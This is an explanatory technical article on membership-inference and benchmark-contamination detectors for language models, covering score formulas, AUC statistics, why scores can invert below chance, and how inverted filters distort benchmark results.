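# How reliable membership-inference and contamination detectors for language models are, and when their scores invert

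## What membership and contamination detectors measure

Membership inference means working out from a trained model's behaviour whether a particular piece of data was in its training data. A text that was in the training data is a member, and one that was not is a non-member. Membership inference began as a privacy attack on classifiers, and auditors now apply it to language models, which assign probabilities to text. When the data are items from a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models), the task is called contamination detection. Contamination is the presence of benchmark items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. A detector is any procedure that gives a text or a whole dataset a score meant to rise with the chance that the model was trained on it.

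Anyone with a model's training data can search it for a given text, but few people outside the developer have access to it. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2025), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, looked at the top ten models on one public leaderboard in October 2024 and found that none had a disclosed training corpus. Without the corpus, the only evidence of what a model was trained on is its behaviour.

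### Why people want the labels

If a test's questions and answers were in a model's training data, the model can score well by recalling the answers, and its score then overstates how well it would do on new questions.

Copyright holders want to know whether a developer trained a model on a particular work. In *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) tried to determine this for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 100 books from Books3, a collection that includes copyrighted books. They drew 100 excerpts from each book, and their detector labelled more than half of the excerpts as members of the training data for nearly 90 of the books. They had set the detector's threshold using 50 books that ChatGPT had apparently memorised and 50 books first published in 2023, and these two groups differ in more than membership. They also audited a model after unlearning,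 which is further training intended to remove the influence of particular texts, and found that it could still produce content related to the books targeted for removal.

Privacy is the oldest motive for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered 604 memorised passages from GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020). One passage contained a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

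The errors that matter most differ between these uses. A false positive in a copyright dispute means wrongly accusing a developer of training on a work, while a false negative in an unlearning audit means certifying that data was removed when it was not.

### What counts as a member

Whether a text was in the training data depends on when two texts count as the same. Fu and colleagues define a function b(x, x′) that equals 1 if texts x and x′ count as the same, and they call x seen if the training data contain any x′ with b(x, x′) = 1. For datasets, they distinguish full contamination, where training included every item, from partial contamination, where it included at least one. A 1,000-item benchmark is therefore partially contaminated whether 1 item leaked or 999 did.

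Developers usually decide whether two texts count as the same by n-gram overlap, meaning a shared run of n consecutive tokens or characters. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, cite a 50-character rule for GPT-4 and an eight-token rule for Llama 3. To test such rules, they trained models from scratch and collected 50-token sequences whose second half a model reproduced word for word when given the first half. They then deleted those sequences from the data and trained again. The retrained model still completed about 40% of them. Some of these sequences had near-duplicates left in the data or shared shorter runs with other documents. Others, such as counting sequences, were so predictable that the model could complete them without having seen a copy. A stricter filter that also removed partial matches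 reduced the share to about 1%.

Ordinary members and non-members also often share text. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, measured this overlap on the Pile, a large public text collection used to train several research models. In its held-out Wikipedia documents, 32.5% of all seven-word runs also occurred somewhere in the training portion, compared with 76.9% in held-out GitHub code.

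A detector can flag an article as training data when the model was trained only on a near-duplicate of it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, fine-tuned many copies of Pythia-2.8B, an openly documented research model, on news articles. They independently varied whether each tested article was in the data and whether a syndicated near-duplicate of it was. They calibrated a detector to flag 1% of absent articles when no near-duplicate was present. When a near-duplicate was present, the detector flagged 99.7% of the absent articles. Paraphrases that kept the meaning but changed the words led to far fewer false positives, with a rate of 10% at a nominal 5%, so the effect came mostly from shared wording.

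An auditor can calculate how much near-duplicates raise a detector's false-positive rate. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 1% of absent articles that have no near-duplicate in the training data and 99.7% of those that do. If one absent article in ten has a near-duplicate, the true false-positive rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 99.7%, or about 11%. The formula holds for any detector, but the 99.7% comes from a fine-tuning set-up in which the detector separated members from clean non-members almost perfectly. That figure may not carry over to pretraining, the long first phase of training on web-scale text.

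*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that near-duplicates should count as members because their content was in the training data, despite small variations. It defines a member as any sequence within a set edit distance of a training sequence. This definition is clearly right for contamination, since a lightly reworded test question reveals the answer as well as the original does. It does not suit a publisher's claim that a developer took the publisher's own copy of a syndicated story, because that claim concerns one specific record. Liu and colleagues advise auditors to give no verdict on exact records wherever they cannot rule out near-duplicates.

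Duan and colleagues point out that a paraphrased leak can be as damaging as an exact one, as with "Q2 2025 release" and "Product launch in Q2, 2025". Shi and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite their test texts and found that their detector separated rewritten members from rewritten non-members nearly as well as it separated the originals. Either the models retained the content apart from its wording, or the score reflected something else that survives a rewrite, such as the text's subject or date.

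### Token probability, loss and perplexity

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens that came before. Write pᵢ for the probability of the token that actually stands in position i. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text of n tokens is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise this product on the training texts, which is the same as lowering the loss. Averaged per token, the loss of a text x is

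L(x) = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ).

Perplexity is the exponential of this average, exp(L(x)). For example, if a text has five tokens with log-probabilities −0.1, −0.3, −0.5, −2.0 and −6.1, these sum to −9.0, so the loss is 1.8 and the perplexity is about 6. A perplexity of 6 means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among six equally likely tokens.

### The basic scores

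In the formulas below, a high score counts as evidence of membership. Shi and colleagues use the same convention, but Duan and colleagues write the same scores with the opposite sign, so a low score indicates membership. An appendix to *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses Shi and colleagues' score to check that a new benchmark was absent from pretraining data, but it states the rule backwards. Values above the threshold are read as "not in pre-training data", which would swap every label if applied as written.

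The simplest detector uses the loss alone:

loss score = −L(x).

Loss-based detectors can mistake predictable text for training data, because loss depends on how predictable a text is as well as on whether it was a member. Carlini and colleagues had GPT-2 generate 200,000 samples and looked for memorised text among those with the lowest perplexity. Many of these were merely repetitive, such as a single phrase repeated many times. Of 100 candidates they picked by perplexity from one set of samples, 9 were memorised.

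Most other scores are attempts to subtract the predictability. Carlini and colleagues did it with zlib, an ordinary file-compression program. With z(x) for the compressed size of the text,

zlib score = −L(x) / z(x).

Repetitive text compresses to a very small size, so the zlib score no longer singles it out for its low loss. Of 100 candidates picked this way from the same set of samples, 59 were memorised. All the samples were 256 tokens long. If lengths vary and L is an average per token, longer texts get better zlib scores merely because their compressed files are larger.

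A second language model can also serve as the yardstick. Writing L′ for its loss,

reference score = L′(x) − L(x).

The score is high if the text is easier to predict for the model under test than for the reference model. Ideally, the reference model is trained on similar data that exclude the text. This is hard to arrange at web scale because everyone collects from the same web. Duan and colleagues tried eight reference models, and most did poorly. A related method, the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), requires more compute. It involves training many models in the same way as the one under test, some with the text and some without, and then testing which group the observed score fits better. Duan and colleagues note that training that many copies is often infeasible for large language models. The near-duplicate experiments above, where LiRA was the main detector, used 128 fine-tuned copies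 of Pythia-2.8B.

Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, dispense with the reference model. They replace a few words of the text to make m slightly altered neighbours x̃₁, …, x̃ₘ, and compare losses:

neighbourhood score = (1/m) × (L(x̃₁) + … + L(x̃ₘ)) − L(x).

Neighbourhood tests compare a sentence's loss with that of edited versions, because training should lower the loss of the exact wording more. But an edited sentence tends to have a higher loss even when the model hasn't seen the original, since the original word usually fits better than a near-synonym. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) tested this on sentences with known numbers of copies in the training data. If memorisation caused the gap in loss between edit and original, the gap should widen with the number of copies. It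 did not in models of 1 and 7 billion parameters. At 13 billion, it rose from 0.332 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies to 0.568 for those with 100 to 999, but the error intervals overlapped. A test that only checked whether the original had a lower loss than its edit would have scored above 0.9 on these data and looked like a strong detector. A positive neighbourhood score is therefore evidence of membership only if it is larger than the score of comparable non-members.

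Min-K%, the score of Shi and colleagues, uses only the least likely tokens:

Min-K% = the average of log pᵢ over the k% of tokens with the lowest pᵢ.

In the five-token example, k = 20 keeps only the least probable token and gives a score of −6.1, while k = 40 keeps the two least probable and gives −4.05. The hypothesis is that a non-member usually contains a few words that the model finds very improbable, and that training on a text removes these outliers. Shi and colleagues chose k = 20 after a small search. Min-K% is also affected by how predictable a text is. According to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024), it tends to label non-members as members if they consist of common words.

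Min-K%++, from Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, corrects each token for the situation in which it occurs. Let μᵢ be the average log-probability that the model would give to a token drawn from its own predictions at position i, and σᵢ the standard deviation of that quantity. The token score is

(log pᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ,

and the score of the text is again the average over the lowest k%. The authors motivate this with an argument that maximum-likelihood training tends to put training examples at or near local peaks of the model's distribution. They prove nothing of the kind for discrete tokens, so the step from continuous data to text is an analogy, but the effect of the correction is easy to see. Suppose a token has probability 0.2 in two different texts. In one, nine other tokens share the remaining 0.8 equally, so the actual token is the favourite, and its score is +2. In the other,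 a single rival takes the whole 0.8, and the score is −2. Min-K% treats the two tokens alike. The price is access: Min-K%++ requires the probabilities of the entire vocabulary at every position, which providers of closed models generally withhold.

Several further families start from other kinds of evidence.

- Context-based detectors, such as ReCaLL and CoDeC, place other text in front of the candidate and measure how its probabilities shift.
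- Output-based detectors use generated text. They check whether the model completes a passage verbatim, or whether its answers vary suspiciously little from one sample to the next. Failure to complete a passage is no evidence of non-membership, as *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* stresses, because models do not memorise all their training data.
- Gradient-based detectors, such as the one in *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026), need the model's weights and examine how a further training step on the text would change them.
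- Dataset-level detectors judge a collection as a whole. Some compare the probability of a benchmark in its published order with that of shuffled orders; dataset inference pools many weak per-text scores.

Researchers still propose new scores of the basic kind, such as *Gap-K%* (2026), which measures the distance between the model's top prediction and the actual next token.

### ROC curves, AUC and low false-positive rates

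To grade a detector, researchers need texts that they know were in the model's training data (members) or were not (non-members). *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure as a game. A fair coin decides whether the next text comes from the members or the non-members, and the detector scores the text and labels it a member if the score is above a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of members that score above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold.

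The area under this curve, the AUC, equals the probability that a random member scores above a random non-member. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means chance performance. For example, if three members have loss scores of −2.0, −2.4 and −3.1, and three non-members have −2.2, −2.9 and −3.5, there are nine member/non-member pairs. The member at −2.0 scores above all three non-members, the one at −2.4 above two, and the one at −3.1 above only the non-member at −3.5. The member scores higher in 6 of the 9 pairs, so the AUC is 0.67.

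Calculating the area under the curve gives the same result. As the threshold moves down from the highest score, the true-positive rate reaches 1/3 before any false positive occurs. It stays at 1/3 until the false-positive rate reaches 1/3, is 2/3 while the false-positive rate goes from 1/3 to 2/3, and is 1 after that. The area is 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 + 1) = 2/3.

An AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that no auditor would use, so papers also report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, often 1%. Wang and colleagues note that a detector that confidently identifies even a small fraction of members is a serious privacy risk. Such a detector may have an unremarkable AUC. A low false-positive rate also matters when flags are used to make accusations, because most candidate texts may be non-members. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidate texts are members. At a 1% false-positive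 rate, the detector flags about 99 non-members, so even if it catches half of the members, about two-thirds of its flags are wrong.

### From score to label

Fu and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on contamination detection and sorted the methods' assumptions into eight categories, most of them specific to one kind of method. More generally, anyone who concludes that a group of texts was in the training data because it scored higher than a comparison group relies on four premises.

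1. Training changed the model's behaviour on the text. For a text that occurred once among trillions of tokens, the change may be too small to find. GPT-2's loss on its training data was only about 10% below its loss on held-out data, even after some twelve passes. In controlled tests, Shi and colleagues found detection harder with larger training sets, fewer occurrences of the text and lower learning rates.

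2. The change went in the assumed direction. For the plain loss score the training objective supplies a reason, since training pushes the loss on members down. Scores that compare two quantities have less to lean on. If training on a text lowers the loss of its neighbours more than its own, the neighbourhood score falls. Training that comes afterwards can also undo or reverse the original change.

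3. Nothing else separates the two groups. The membership signal is the part of a score difference that training on the members caused; differences in date, subject, style or quality can add to it or cancel it. Wang and colleagues give an extreme case: if someone put the same stock phrase at the start of every training text and of no other, a program with no access to the model could tell members from non-members almost perfectly. Such a program is known as a blind baseline.

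4. The sample is large enough to show the difference. Three members and three non-members can rank in 20 equally likely orders if the scores carry no information, and 7 of those orders give an AUC of 0.67 or more. The result worked out above would thus arise by luck about one time in three. With 1,000 texts on each side, Wang and colleagues report standard errors of about 0.013, so an AUC of 0.51 is still indistinguishable from chance. A false-positive rate of 1% takes hundreds of non-members to measure at all.

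## What an AUC below one half means

An AUC below 0.5 means that, in the sample tested, a random member usually scored below a random non-member. Multiplying every score by −1 reverses the ranking, so an AUC of A becomes 1 − A. In the six-text example above, this lowers the AUC from 0.67 to 0.33.

An AUC of 0.10, which the context-based detector ReCaLL has produced, separates members from non-members as well as an AUC of 0.90 does, but with the scores reversed. *Powerful statistical inference for nested data using sufficient summary statistics* (Dowding and Haufe, 2017) counts both 0 and 1 as perfect separation. But an auditor who has scores only for texts of unknown membership can't tell a 0.10 detector from a 0.90 one. If both orientations are equally likely, choosing one by coin toss gives an expected AUC of (0.10 + 0.90)/2 = 0.5, the same as random guessing. To find the right orientation,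 the auditor needs texts of known membership, scored under the same conditions as the texts under audit. An auditor who lacks them and trusts the published orientation will label most members as unseen if the detector's scores are inverted.

The mirror image holds for the AUC but not for the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. That rate depends on the texts at the top of the ranking, and reversing the score puts different texts there. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, a detector called MoPe, which perturbs the model's weights, had an AUC of 0.487 on the smallest model. Yet it caught 2.5% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, where chance would give 1%. Reversing it would raise the AUC to 0.513 and discard the flags that looked most useful. (The advantage shrank on larger models, so it may have been luck.)

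An AUC of exactly 0.5 is also possible when the two groups have very different score distributions. Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, simulated two groups with the same average score but standard deviations of 0.1 and 3. The AUC settled at 0.5 because a score from the wide group is equally likely to lie above or below one from the narrow group. If the members were the wide group, a threshold that flags 1% of non-members would flag about 47% of members.

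The term "inversion" is best reserved for an AUC that is systematically below 0.5 by a statistically clear margin. A single AUC below 0.5 can come from sampling noise, a sign or label error in the code, a difference between the member and non-member texts, or a real effect of training that shifts scores in the unexpected direction.

### Sampling noise

If n members and m non-members have scores from the same distribution, every ranking of them is equally likely, and the AUC varies around 0.5 with a standard error of

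√((n + m + 1) / (12nm)).

Dowding and Haufe give nm(n + m + 1)/12 as the variance of the number of member/non-member pairs in which the member scores higher. Dividing that number by nm gives the AUC, so the variance of the AUC is (n + m + 1)/(12nm).

| Texts on each side | Standard error at chance | AUC that chance falls below one time in 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.058 | 0.386 |
| 200 | 0.029 | 0.443 |
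| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.475 |

With 1,000 texts a side, an AUC of 0.487 is one standard error below 0.5. Chance produces a deviation at least that large, in either direction, nearly one time in three. With 50 texts a side, an AUC of 0.42 is 1.4 standard errors below 0.5, and chance produces a deviation at least that large about one time in six. With 1,000 texts a side, the same 0.42 would be more than six standard errors below 0.5, which is too far for noise to be a plausible explanation. Noise is also not a plausible explanation for an AUC of 0.10 from 50 texts a side. The standard error is different when the true AUC is not 0.5, and the approximation that Dowding and Haufe give for that case yields 0.032 here, so the true AUC is probably between about 0.04 and 0.16.

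Wang and colleagues tested six detectors on five sizes of Pythia, and 20 of the 30 AUCs were below 0.5. These results could still be noise, since the lowest was 0.487 and a blind baseline got 0.490 on the same benchmark. The 30 results are also far from independent. The plain loss score had an AUC of 0.512 or 0.513 on four of the five models, presumably because each model scored the same texts. If the members in a sample happen to be slightly easier to predict than the non-members, they will be easier for every model. Agreement between models on one sample therefore doesn't rule out noise, but repeating the test on a fresh sample of texts can.

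The formula holds when the two groups have identical score distributions, but the real noise can be larger when the distributions differ. In Grendár's simulation, with 1,000 scores in each group and very unequal spreads, the AUC had a standard deviation of 0.0155, about a fifth more than the formula's 0.0129. Training could well change the spread of scores as well as their average, and Grendár derives an estimate of the standard error that allows for unequal spreads.

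The formula also requires independent texts. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) count each cluster of related items as one unit of evidence, and never count near-duplicates or repeated samples from one item separately. If excerpts from the same book score alike, 1,000 excerpts from 50 books may behave more like 50 texts than 1,000. In that case the appropriate standard error is closer to 0.058 than to 0.013.

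### Errors in the code, differences in the texts and effects of training

If an AUC stays below one half in a large fresh sample, something is causing it, and a coding mistake is the easiest cause to check for. For example, according to *Build a ROC curve* in the manual for pROC, a widely used package for ROC curves in the programming language R, the package by default treats the first of the sorted labels as the control group. It therefore swaps the two groups in data labelled "control" and "case". It would also swap "member" and "non-member", because "member" comes first alphabetically.

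A second default in pROC can hide the mistake. Unless the user sets the direction of comparison, pROC picks it from the data by checking which group has the higher median. In the manual's example, reversing the labels leaves the AUC unchanged. A researcher could then publish an AUC that looks correct alongside a threshold rule that labels every text the wrong way round.

To test the code, an auditor can train a small model for many passes on a few hundred texts, then use the plain loss score to rank those texts against comparable unseen ones. The score should rank the training texts far above the unseen ones, so an AUC near 0 points to a sign or label error. Plain loss suits this test better than a context-based detector because the direction of its score is not in doubt.

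If the code is right, the gap could come from the texts themselves or from training on them. One test is to compute the AUC on the same texts with a model trained on neither group. If it is just as low, the non-members were easier to predict from the start. Another test is to swap the roles by training a second model on the former non-members, relabeling the texts, and computing the AUC again. If the gap came from the texts, an AUC of 0.3 would become something like 0.7. If it came from training, the AUC would stay below one half, because whichever group the model was trained on scores lower. A coding error would also keep the AUC below one half, which is a reason to check the code first.

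Both causes can be present at once, and then the size of the training effect has to be measured by subtraction. Shihab and colleagues did this with Pythia-160m. They continued training the model on general text mixed with four copies each of 200 items from SQuAD, a question-answering benchmark. For each of five random seeds, they also ran a matched continuation without the items. In both runs they measured the gap in scores between those 200 items and 200 held-out ones, then subtracted the clean run's gap from the contaminated run's.

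Exact copies left the largest effect, followed by paraphrases and then versions with shuffled word order. Exposure to the answers alone also seemed to leave a signal, but comparison with the clean runs showed that this was drift in the baseline. An auditor who looked only at the contaminated runs would have mistaken this drift for a membership signal. Subtracting the clean-run result also works when the difference is negative, and a negative difference that recurs across seeds is good evidence that training lowered the members' scores.

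### Choosing the orientation after the fact

A researcher who finds an AUC of 0.42 can't validly reverse the score and report 0.58 on the same data. The larger of AUC and 1 − AUC is never below 0.5, so reporting it can make noise look like signal. For a detector with no information, the AUC is roughly normally distributed around 0.5, and its average distance from 0.5 is 0.80 standard errors. With 50 texts a side, the standard error is 0.058, so the larger value averages about 0.55. With 1,000 a side, it averages 0.51. Choosing the direction after seeing the result also doubles the false-alarm rate of a one-sided test, from a nominal 5% to 10%.

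Trying several detectors makes this worse. If a researcher tests six unrelated detectors, none of which has any signal, on 50 members and 50 non-members and can reverse any detector's scores, the best AUC will be 0.59 or higher about half the time.

Software can choose the direction of the comparison without the researcher noticing. pROC's *Frequently asked questions* includes one from a user who randomised a dataset and still got AUCs above 0.5. This happened because pROC chose the direction automatically. According to the manual, users should set it themselves whenever they resample or randomise data. An auditor who forgets this will also get misleading results from a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by recomputing the AUC on resampled data. When a resample's AUC falls on the other side of 0.5, pROC may flip it, so the interval looks narrower and further from chance than it should.

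Researchers can legitimately test whether the AUC differs from 0.5 in either direction, provided they planned a two-sided test. Grendár cites a 1951 result by Van Dantzig that the standard rank test will, with enough data, detect any departure from 0.5, above or below. A significant result shows that the two groups score differently but does not identify the cause.

To use a reversed score for labelling, the researcher has to learn the direction on one set of texts and measure performance on another. Shihab and colleagues choose the orientation on a training split and freeze it before they open the data for the audit. Their method also gives a lower bound on the contaminated share of a benchmark, and it shows how a reversed score can do damage in a formula that looks harmless. The basic estimate of the share is

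(audit mean − clean mean) / (seen mean − clean mean),

where the three means are the average scores of the benchmark, of known clean items and of known seen items. Suppose that the score is reversed, with a clean mean of 0.60 and a seen mean of 0.40, and that a quarter of the benchmark is contaminated, so its mean is 0.55. The estimate is −0.05/−0.20 = 0.25, which is correct. To get a lower bound, the method subtracts an allowance for error from the numerator and adds one to the denominator. With allowances of 0.05, this gives −0.10/−0.15 = 0.67. Because both numbers are negative, the adjustments push the estimate up instead of down, and the supposed lower bound is far above the truth. Shihab and colleagues therefore set the bound to 0 whenever the denominator is not positive. A reversed score then yields no finding, where the unguarded formula would have yielded a false one.

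An orientation that works on held-out texts may still fail on the next dataset. If an inversion occurred because older non-members were easier to predict, a dataset whose members are easier to predict will reverse it again. A researcher who knows the cause can say where the reversed orientation should apply. A low AUC alone gives no basis for this, so a researcher who doesn't know the cause needs known members and non-members from each new setting.

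### Trained classifiers that fall below chance

The scores discussed so far are fixed formulas, but some detectors and all blind baselines are classifiers trained on labelled examples. In small samples, these classifiers can score well below chance for a reason unrelated to language models.

Researchers with few examples often use leave-one-out cross-validation. They hold out one item, train on the others, predict the one held out, and repeat this for every item, then compute a single AUC from the pooled predictions. Suppose there are ten members and ten non-members, and the text carries no information about membership. When a member is held out, 9 of the 19 training items are members, or 47%. When a non-member is held out, 10 of the 19 are, or 53%. A classifier that has learned nothing from the text predicts roughly the share of members in its training data. It gives every held-out member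 0.47 and every held-out non-member 0.53, so the AUC is 0.

*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2025) proved that this negative correlation between the held-out label and the training average arises in every leave-one-out analysis, regardless of the data or model. With N items, the share of members in the training data is 1/(N − 1) lower when the held-out item is a member than when it is a non-member. Because an AUC depends only on the order of the scores, even this small difference is enough to push it below one half if nothing else moves the predictions. On random features and labels, logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.23. Random forests and a nearest-neighbour classifier, whose predictions stay less close to the training average, both had 0.48. Reversing the logistic regression's scores would have produced an apparent AUC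 of 0.77 from random data.

The bias matters most where the signal is weak, as it usually is in membership inference. It also occurs in samples larger than a few dozen. In simulations with 250 to 300 items, Austin and colleagues built a predictor that exploits the shift by returning the negative of the training average. It scored a perfect 1.00 with one item held out at a time and still scored 0.55 with 100 held out. *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies* had described the same kind of pessimistic bias in genetics and found that it could outweigh the real signal in samples of fewer than about 100.

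The worse danger for an auditor is false reassurance. Someone who runs a blind baseline to check that two sets of texts are matched hopes for an AUC near 0.5. If the texts differ enough that an unbiased test would give 0.6, the bias can lower the result to 0.5 and make the sets look matched.

The remedy is to keep the share of members in the training data the same every time. When the groups are the same size, holding out one member and one non-member together does this, and it brought the average AUC back to 0.50 in Austin and colleagues' simulations. Their more general method drops one random training item of the opposite label for each item held out. Across 49 public datasets, it raised the median AUC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. Several datasets had an AUC of 0 under the ordinary procedure, but none fell below 0.4 under the corrected one. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem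 by training their blind baselines on 4,000 texts from each group and testing them on a separate 1,000 from each.

Careful matching can cause a similar failure. *The Same Analysis Approach* (2017), a paper on brain imaging, shows that a variable balanced across a whole experiment can become unbalanced once the data are split for cross-validation. The same can happen in a membership test. Suppose an auditor takes one member and one non-member from each of 50 websites. If the auditor holds out the member from one site, the only text from that site left to train the classifier is a non-member, so a classifier that recognises the site will predict "non-member". It will get every other text wrong for the same reason. Holding out both texts from a site together prevents this.

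In some datasets, a classifier can do worse than chance on held-out items even though the labels carry real information. This is called anti-learning. The simplest case has four items described by two yes/no features, with label A if the features agree and B if they differ. If the item with two noes is held out, the only A left has two yeses. The held-out item shares no features with that A but shares one with each B, so a classifier that weighs the features separately wrongly predicts B. It gets the other three items wrong in the same way when each is held out. On three larger synthetic datasets, *Teaching Key Machine Learning Principles Using Anti-learning Datasets* (2020) reports 0% accuracy for naive Bayes, a classifier of this type, under leave-one-out testing.

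Anti-learning can justify reversing a classifier, but it is hard to establish from a low score alone. *Supervised Learning and Anti-learning of Colorectal Cancer Classes and Survival Rates* (2013) found test accuracies slightly below 50% on a cancer dataset and inverted the predictions. On one version of the data, this gave 58.5% accuracy, compared with 46.3% for the best method without inversion. The decision to invert was based on the same results it improved, so the 58.5% has the selection bias described above. Only a test on new patients could show how much of that accuracy is real.

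### What inverted labels do to a benchmark score

Evaluators who suspect contamination sometimes run a detector on a benchmark, remove the items it flags, and compute the score on the rest. If the detector is inverted, this is worse than not filtering, because it tends to remove clean items and keep contaminated ones.

Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 100 items are contaminated, and a model gets 50% of the clean items and 90% of the contaminated ones right. Its overall accuracy is (80 × 50% + 20 × 90%)/100 = 58%, although its true ability is 50%.

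- A reasonably good filter removes 15 contaminated and 5 clean items. That leaves 75 clean and 5 contaminated, and an accuracy of 52.5%.
- An inverted filter removes 40 clean items. That leaves 40 clean and 20 contaminated, and an accuracy of 63%.

The inverted filter raises the overstatement from 8 points to 13, and the evaluator now believes the score is clean. If a coding error swapped every label of the good filter, the evaluator would keep only the 15 contaminated and 5 clean items that should have been removed, and would report a score of 80%.

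Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, give the general formula. Let α be the contaminated share of the benchmark, FPR the share of clean items that the filter wrongly removes, and FNR the share of contaminated items that it misses. If accuracy is C on clean items and D on contaminated ones, the accuracy after filtering is

[(1 − α)(1 − FPR)C + α × FNR × D] / [(1 − α)(1 − FPR) + α × FNR].

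In the example, the good filter has a false-positive rate of 5/80 and a false-negative rate of 5/20, while the inverted filter has rates of 40/80 and 1. Filtering reduces the contaminated share only if it removes a larger fraction of the contaminated items than of the clean ones, which means the true-positive rate (one minus the false-negative rate) must exceed the false-positive rate. A filter that removes items at random has equal expected true-positive and false-positive rates, which puts it on the diagonal of the ROC plot, and it leaves the expected accuracy at 58%. A filter below the diagonal raises the contaminated share.

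Even when a detector's AUC is above one half, filtering out the items it flags can leave a benchmark score inflated. Chai and colleagues contaminated a model with items from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and filtered them with Min-K%, which missed about 14% of contaminated items at a 10% false-positive rate. If the model scores 50% on clean items and 90% on contaminated ones, as in their simulation, these error rates give a filtered accuracy of 51.5% when a fifth of the benchmark is contaminated, 55% when half is, and 65% when four-fifths is. They present the analysis as a reason to prefer their own method, which alters the model's input at test time instead of removing items, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that method. The miss rate is probably higher in other settings, because their models were fine-tuned on the leaked items, up to five times each, which makes detection easier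 than for items seen once in pretraining.

The formula also assumes that the surviving clean items are typical of all clean items, and the surviving contaminated items of all contaminated items. This is unlikely to hold for detectors based on probability, because they are biased towards flagging predictable text. If the model also answers the predictable items well, removing them makes the filtered benchmark harder than the original. A low score after filtering might then reflect both the harder mix of items and the removal of leaked ones.

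Removing every leaked item may still leave an inflated score, because training on some of a benchmark's items can change the model's answers to the rest. Chai and colleagues fine-tuned a Mistral model on three copies each of leaked items from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. The model scored 98% on those items and 86% on TruthfulQA items it had not been trained on, so even a perfect detector would leave the evaluator with a score of about 86%. A model fine-tuned without any of the benchmark scored 27% on the same unseen items. The difference was much smaller for MMLU, with 48% against 41%.

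## How well detectors do when members and non-members are matched

A membership score can only work if training on a text changed how the model behaves on it. The first large test of this for pretraining found little sign of such a change. In 2024, Duan and colleagues ran five detectors (loss, zlib, reference, neighbourhood and Min-K%) on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. They took members from the training portion of the Pile and non-members from its held-out portion, and cut each text to at most 200 words. No detector had an AUC above 0.6 on any of the seven kinds of text except GitHub code. For the largest model, on a sample from the whole Pile, the loss score had an AUC of 0.513 and the reference score, the best of the five, had 0.558.

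### Two explanations for the near-chance results

Duan and colleagues' first explanation is that a language model trains on an enormous amount of text about once, so no single text affects it much. They tested this on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. For each checkpoint, they drew members from the 100 training steps just before it, so that the members were always equally recent. Detection improved sharply over the first few thousand steps, then declined as the model trained on more data. In a separate family of models trained on the same data several times, the AUC rose roughly in line with the number of passes.

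The second explanation is that unseen text overlaps heavily with seen text. To test it, Duan and colleagues kept only non-members that shared at most 20% of their seven-word runs with the training data. The loss score's AUC on Wikipedia rose from 0.516 to 0.666, and Min-K%'s on biomedical papers rose from 0.512 to 0.792. These increases are hard to interpret because the filter selects the non-members least like the training data. Such texts would probably be harder to predict than the members even for a model that had seen neither group. Duan and colleagues say that the filter departs from the standard membership test, and they advise against building benchmarks this way.

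The first explanation has better support than overlap, which also fails to explain which kinds of text are easy to detect. GitHub code had the most overlap of the sources tested and was by far the easiest to detect. But a collection of maths problems had nearly as much overlap, at 72.8%, and a loss AUC of 0.485, slightly below chance.

### Splitting the data by training order

The Pile's held-out portion does not perfectly match its training portion. These Pythia models were trained on a deduplicated training set, and Duan and colleagues then removed held-out texts that overlapped too much with it. Wang and colleagues explain why this one-sided cleaning creates a difference. If two copies of a rare document land in the training portion, deduplication removes one, but if they land in the held-out portion, both survive because held-out texts are compared only with training texts. Wang and colleagues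 cite a finding by Meeus and colleagues that a classifier using only word counts reached an AUC of up to 0.86 on some splits cleaned this way. Deduplicating everything together and then splitting at random would be sound, but it can't be done after the model has been trained.

Their benchmark gets a random split from the order in which the model read its data:

1. Pythia's developers packed the deduplicated text into pieces of fixed length, shuffled them and published the order.
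2. Wang and colleagues took the checkpoint at step 97,000, shortly before the end of the first pass at about step 98,500.
3. They drew members at random from the pieces read before step 97,000, and non-members from the pieces read between then and step 98,500.
4. They scored both groups with the checkpoint, which had read the members and not yet reached the non-members.

The shuffle acts as random assignment, so the two groups differ only in membership, except for differences that arise by chance. Four kinds of blind baseline had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505.

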